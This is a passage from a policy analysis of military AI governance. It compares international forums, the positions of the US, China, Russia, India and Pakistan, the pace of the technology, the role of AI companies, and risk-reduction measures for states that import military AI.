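Other promises work because a violation would be visible. If a state says that its uncrewed boats will not fire first, the other side's cameras will probably record a breach. Satellites can show that an exercise was ten times larger than the notice said. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest managing behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone, but acknowledge that states then learn of a violation only after the damage is done. Such late detection is tolerable for a collision at sea but would be useless for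 a program whose only forbidden act was helping to launch a nuclear first strike.

A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control is an exception. Outsiders cannot see a violation, but most governments have their own reasons to keep the promise. Even so, no state should reduce its defences because another state has made it.

Promises to limit hidden capabilities fail without verification. If a navy promised not to use AI to track missile submarines, a rival that believed the promise might spend less on making its submarines quiet, which would make secret cheating very valuable. The same applies to limits on the accuracy of targeting software, promises not to connect sensors to strike forces, and any agreement to cut weapons in exchange for restraint in AI. In each case, inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret systems.

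An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, while courts and laws would force the United States and its allies to comply. This is a good reason to reject an unverified cap on military AI, but a much weaker reason to reject an exchange of notices of military exercises. If China stopped sending notices or sent false ones, the United States could stop sending its own the next day and would have lost almost nothing.

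## Forums and the positions of states

Rival states need a forum to agree on even a simple exchange of notices about military exercises. They have many forums for discussing military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how the subject spread across bodies inside and outside the United Nations during 2025. The table compares the main ones.

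| Forum | Who takes part | Who is missing | What it may discuss | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral channels | Two rivals | Allies, and third parties such as Ukraine | Anything, including secrets | A US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, agreed on paper |
| P5 process | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | Nuclear doctrine and risk reduction | A glossary of nuclear terms; one online expert discussion of AI |
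| Non-Proliferation Treaty review | 191 member states | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea says it has left | Disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy | No agreed document in 2026; next conference in 2031 |
| Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) | About 40 states, including India, Israel and Pakistan | North Korea | Conditions for disarmament, and risk reduction until then | Informal discussion; no commitments on AI |
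| REAIM summits | About 80 states in 2026, with companies and researchers | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | All military AI | Recommendations that 35 states endorsed |
| General Assembly exchanges | All UN members, with companies, academics and the Red Cross | The United States, by choice | All military AI | Broad agreement to keep talking |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | 128 parties to a weapons convention | North Korea and others outside the convention | Lethal autonomous weapons | A definition, and two more years to write a text |
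| Regional bodies | Neighbouring states | Most outside powers | Whatever the members allow | Mostly statements and consultations |

Of the forums where states discuss military AI, only the General Assembly includes all nine nuclear-armed states, and the United States did not take part in its exchanges on the subject. Eight of the nine belong to the convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons, but those talks do not cover nuclear command or most decision-support systems.

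The P5 process may suit technical work better than grand declarations. The five governments have met regularly since 2009. China led work on their first glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015, so adding AI terms would be a familiar task. They could start with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which China and the United States define differently.

CEND deserves more attention than it gets. The United States launched it during President Trump's first term, so his current administration would find it hard to dismiss as a foreign scheme. One of its working groups deals with interim measures to reduce nuclear risks, and India and Pakistan can take part without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and colleagues recommend using CEND's working groups and the REAIM summits to exchange views on AI and nuclear weapons. But CEND has never negotiated anything, and although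 its informality makes it easy for states to attend, it also lets them ignore it.

Regional bodies can address local dangers that a global text would miss. The defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a joint statement on military AI in February 2025. Small Wars Journal suggests using the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, where an earlier meeting led to guiding principles for protecting undersea infrastructure. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) held regional consultations in 2025, funded by South Korea and Spain and summarized in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026). However, India and Pakistan have no effective regional forum for military matters.

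### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023 to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, both endorsed the call to action at the first summit in The Hague. Only the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and neither country endorsed the recommendations from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

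The Spanish text included a call for governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Only 35 of the 80 states present signed it (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), though more than 60 had endorsed the Blueprint. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe China and the United States as increasingly detached from the summits, "at least for the moment".

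The Political Declaration on military AI has fared no better. Its supporters had formed working groups to put its principles into practice, but the United States has suspended its efforts, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Nearly 60 states are still listed as endorsers. China, India, Pakistan and Russia never joined, so even when the declaration was most active, it mostly coordinated friendly governments. That did little to reassure rivals, though it had some value because allies also need to know how one another's systems behave.

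Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, the summits could be most useful for giving countries in the global south access to the companies that build the technology. That seems more useful than another declaration that fewer states will sign.

### From resolution 79/239 to the Geneva exchanges

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea led the drafting, and the United States was one of the sponsors. The text recognizes opportunities as well as risks, as Afina and Paoli (2025) note in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution led to a report by the UN secretary-general in 2025.

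A year later the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58, this time with the United States voting against. It called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to industry as well as governments, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) lists thirteen sessions, on topics including the meaning of "AI in the military domain", nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the gap between advanced armed forces and everyone else.

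Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, but agreed on none of them. Most governments wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Several wanted to limit its mandate to specific subjects such as confidence-building measures (CBMs).

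That narrower mandate would be much better for risk reduction. A group that discussed all of military AI would spend its first years on definitions and the law of war. A group on CBMs could draft a common form for national declarations or a list of contact points, which pairs of rivals could then adapt. Small delegations would also find its work easier to follow. Just Security warns of fatigue among diplomats who already have to attend UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

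The Security Council is less promising because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, though the Council can still draw attention to the subject. Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*) argued at an open debate there on 24 November that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980. Its members add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, but they have not adopted a new one since 2003. An expert group on autonomous weapons has worked under the convention since 2016.

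On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Burkhalter reports for Swissinfo that members agreed on a definition of these weapons and some basic principles. A shared definition could also help with risk reduction, because two navies that exchange declarations about autonomous vessels need to mean the same thing by "autonomous".

On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating a treaty. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was preparing the decision, suggested 15 days in each of two years, with a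 draft protocol by 2028.

The review conference in Geneva kept Schialer's date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. On 21 November it gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an "international instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had wanted voluntary norms and proposed a five-year path towards them.

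The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought it much too weak. Both judgements are fair. The mandate is the first to call for an instrument from the group and not just the elements of one, but the two states that did most to weaken the mandate can also block whatever the group writes.

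### Votes and vetoes

Any member of the convention can block a decision because it works by consensus. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it could pass resolution 80/58 over American and Russian opposition. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have good reason to prefer voting, because a treaty without the major military powers could still stigmatize a weapon and pressure companies and allies.

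A risk-reduction agreement between rivals does nothing if one of them has rejected it. A majority vote cannot make an American duty officer answer a Chinese call. Just Security suggests that a new UN process could attract Russia and the United States by requiring consensus for any outcome. Any state could then block an outcome, but this is a smaller drawback for confidence-building measures (CBMs) than it seems, because a state that refuses to send a voluntary notice would not send one after losing a vote either.

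Even here, requiring consensus lets one government hold up the agenda itself. In 2026 the United States objected to an item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which every UN member can attend, and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. A sensible compromise would let a majority choose topics and meeting dates but require consensus for any commitment.

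### What the major powers want

The United States has reversed its policy since 2024. It sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on military AI, voted against the second a year later and did not attend the June exchanges. It gives sovereignty as its reason, rejecting the idea that the UN should decide the future of AI. It objects more to the forum than to the subject, since the same administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China in September 2026. Washington may still accept measures that it can negotiate directly and present as its own.

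Russia also voted against both resolutions, but it came to Geneva and submitted a working paper. Russia says it would accept consensus-based talks that include all the major powers. It called the REAIM process "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as a forum, knowing that American objections had just prevented that body from meeting formally. An American boycott therefore gives Russia an excuse, since it can support talks in principle while setting a condition that others cannot meet.

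Russia used to argue that new rules would be premature. In 2017 it told the expert group that the main difficulty in discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples, and that people understood the weapons too poorly to restrict them. That argument is hard to maintain after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine. By November 2026 Russia was relying mainly on the claim that existing law covers such weapons, which also leads it to reject new rules.

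Russia evidently does not think international rules on civilian AI are premature. On 24 or 25 November a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

China voted for resolution 80/58 and supports a new UN process. It says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons narrowly. They would have to be lethal, act with no human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so a ban would require China to give up almost nothing. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls the Chinese position strategically ambiguous.

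### Why China distrusts nuclear risk reduction

China is more cautious when the talks concern nuclear weapons. Perry World House considers it essential to understand China's distinctive thinking about nuclear risk reduction if new approaches are to succeed, and cites the Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang. In a 2022 article, Wu judged it extremely unlikely that a conventional war with the United States would inadvertently become nuclear. He argued that China's retaliatory forces would mostly survive and that its leaders keep tight central control over the weapons. His 2025 article, *Keeping Pace with the Times*, considers how China's arms control tradition might have to adapt to new challenges.

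A Chinese official who accepted Wu's 2022 analysis would see little benefit in many American proposals, because they would address the small danger of accidental escalation but not the larger danger of an American effort to gain the ability to disarm China. The proposals could also make matters worse, since openness about numbers and locations harms the smaller force more, and some officials believe that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast.

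China prefers promises about intentions. In July 2024 it proposed that the P5 negotiate a treaty pledging never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States has refused to make such a pledge, partly to protect allies who fear a conventional attack. American officials also doubt that anyone could rely on the pledge in a war.

Wu may be too confident, because his conclusion depends on American strikes missing most of China's nuclear forces and command links, and better AI for finding targets could weaken both assumptions. Negotiators still have to deal with the Chinese view as it is. A proposal about AI would have a better chance in Beijing if it limited actions by both sides, such as interfering with each other's command networks, than if it asked China to disclose its capabilities.

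### India, Pakistan, Europe and the rest

India has not supported most of these initiatives. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, arguing that the subject belonged in the weapons convention. It has endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM Blueprint, and has written its own framework for trustworthy military AI. In 2013, Pakistan was among the first countries to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 it proposed a legal instrument on them.

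India's and Pakistan's positions partly reflect the balance of power between them. Pakistan has the smaller economy and would gain more from rules that held back Indian technology. India also measures itself against China, so it will not accept limits that apply only to South Asia. Notifying each other about drones near the border would be easier for both states, because neither would have to give up a weapon or settle what China must do.

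European states run many of the multilateral processes but take different positions. The Netherlands told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that AI "can protect civilians and prevent wars" in the right hands (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *UNGA 1C80*). The Dutch government wants AI used responsibly under existing law. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the seven countries that pressed for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. France and the United Kingdom support talks on military AI in general but resist General Assembly texts about their nuclear forces.

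Most states without nuclear weapons want binding rules. In November 2026, 98 states supported or were open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by JURIST. States without nuclear weapons can't make two nuclear powers install a hotline, but they would suffer from a nuclear war too, and their votes keep the subject on the agenda when the nuclear powers would prefer to drop it.

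### Is AI an easier opening than nuclear limits?

Perry World House thinks states may be more likely to cooperate on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on most other issues in either field. One reason is China's status. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia or the United States and refuses to negotiate as if it were their equal, but it is a leader in AI alongside the United States, so it does not have to bargain from a weaker position there.

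Events in 2024 support this argument. In July, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later in Lima, President Xi accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments reached this agreement about AI and nuclear weapons when they could not discuss the weapons themselves.

Sceptics reply that the Lima sentence produced no results for two years. It did not restart the suspended talks or limit any state's arsenal. Perry World House itself describes governments investing in deterrence. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal, China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, and the United States is expanding its missile defences. A promise about AI affects none of this, and leaders could use one to look responsible while building up their forces.

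The danger of diversion is real, but for now AI talks are not displacing negotiations on nuclear limits, because none were under way in late 2026. The diversion argument would become much stronger if such negotiations began and a government offered AI measures in place of cuts. The simplest safeguard would be to choose AI topics that also require discussion of nuclear forces. Officials who discuss how software handles a missile warning will soon have to discuss alert levels and decision times, whereas they can avoid both for years if they only compare general principles for responsible AI.

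Starting with AI also makes talks easier only in some settings. It helped Washington and Beijing talk to each other, but at the UN it gave the United States a new reason not to take part. AI may be easier to discuss than warheads, but it would be harder to limit.

### Does the technology move too fast for agreements?

Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has been slow. The expert group took ten years to agree on a definition. ChatGPT was released about two-thirds of the way through that period, and any text that mentioned the best systems of 2016 would now be out of date.

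Perry World House replied that armed forces adopt technology slowly, which fits the American targeting system Maven fairly well. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and it was nine years before American forces used Maven to help choose targets in a large air war, against Iran. They first had to train staff, connect databases and learn when to trust the results.

The first integration takes years, but once a system like Maven exists, engineers can put a new model into it quickly, possibly within months. American forces were reportedly using Claude in the campaign against Iran within about sixteen months of Anthropic's agreement with Palantir. Slow adoption in the past therefore does not guarantee that future adoption will be slow.

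Suppose negotiators need three years to finish an agreement, developers release a better model every six months, and a procedure for approving strikes lasts twelve years. If talks begin when both the model and the procedure are new, a rule about the model would be six generations out of date at signature, while a rule about the procedure would have nine useful years left. This favours rules on who must approve an attack, how far an uncrewed boat must stay from a warship and when one government must call another.

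Such rules would still need updating, and an agreement on AI could copy the annual reviews of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. If AI development speeds up further, a yearly review may be too slow, and officials would need authority to make small changes between meetings. No review can help if a new capability changes the military balance before the other side notices it, so the pace of AI development remains a strong objection to any agreement that depends on knowing what a rival's software can do.

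### Companies without a seat

Companies know more than most diplomats about how military AI systems fail, and control the updates. They can attend REAIM summits, and industry took part in the June exchanges. Microsoft helps fund the UNIDIR programme that organized the regional consultations. But companies do not vote, sign agreements or answer hotlines, and a promise between governments binds them only through national law or contracts.

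Some AI companies have tried to set limits themselves. CIGI reports that OpenAI's head of national security defended the company's agreement with the Pentagon on the grounds that it restricts the models to cloud computing. She argued that the models could not be built directly into weapons or sensors, which need software that runs on the device. The restriction may keep a model out of a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does not stop a model in a data centre from ranking targets or interpreting a warning, and much of the risk of escalation comes from those uses.

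Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). CIGI thinks the dispute has encouraged start-ups that want to put AI into weapons. A company's refusal may therefore affect who supplies a system more than whether an armed force gets one.

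The chemical industry's role in the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for how AI developers could participate. Governments negotiating the convention met industry representatives in Canberra in 1989, and companies helped work out inspections that would protect trade secrets. AI developers could similarly advise on which incidents their monitoring can detect, how quickly they can halt an agent and what an operator's log should record. Governments would have to treat the advice with some suspicion, since the same firms sell to armed forces. Chinese and American companies are also unlikely to speak freely in front of each other's officials, so each government may have to consult its own companies first.

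### Helping states that import military AI

Most countries will buy military AI instead of developing it. Argüello argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) that such a country may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". The supplier may control updates, store the data abroad and owe legal duties to its own government. In the American court case, the judges accepted that a supplier's continuing influence over its models could be a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That risk would be greater for a small defence ministry buying from a foreign company than for the Pentagon.

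Suppose a country buys software to watch its border. One night the supplier installs an update, and the next morning the software reports forty missile launchers across the frontier where it had detected lorries the day before. The country's officers cannot tell whether the neighbour has deployed launchers or the update has changed the software's output. An up-to-date record of software versions would let them check the update before raising the alarm.

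Argüello recommends that a state importing military AI learn which models and data it uses, who can alter them, how to investigate a failure and how to retire a system safely. Before buying, the state should ask about remote updates, audit rights and which country's law governs the supplier. She wants outside help to build these skills before it provides sensitive military capabilities. States could practise without revealing secrets, for example by simulating incidents or reviewing one another's rules.

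Nuclear rivals can rely partly on foreign technology in a crisis, which complicates the objection that the gravest dangers lie between nuclear powers that build their own systems. In May 2025, India used Israeli-designed loitering munitions and Pakistan used Turkish drones. Better knowledge of these systems could have helped each side explain what its own drones were doing.

Training can also make an army more effective, and sellers may offer it mainly to win customers. Argüello's package includes nine capacities, too many for a ministry with three AI specialists to build at once. Neighbours could share a testing team or a list of questions for suppliers. UNIDIR's centre on AI, which opened in Geneva in June 2026, could help train officials who do not depend on a seller. A ministry with very little money could start with the purchase contract, which could require the supplier to announce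 every update and let the buyer delay any update except an urgent security fix during a crisis.
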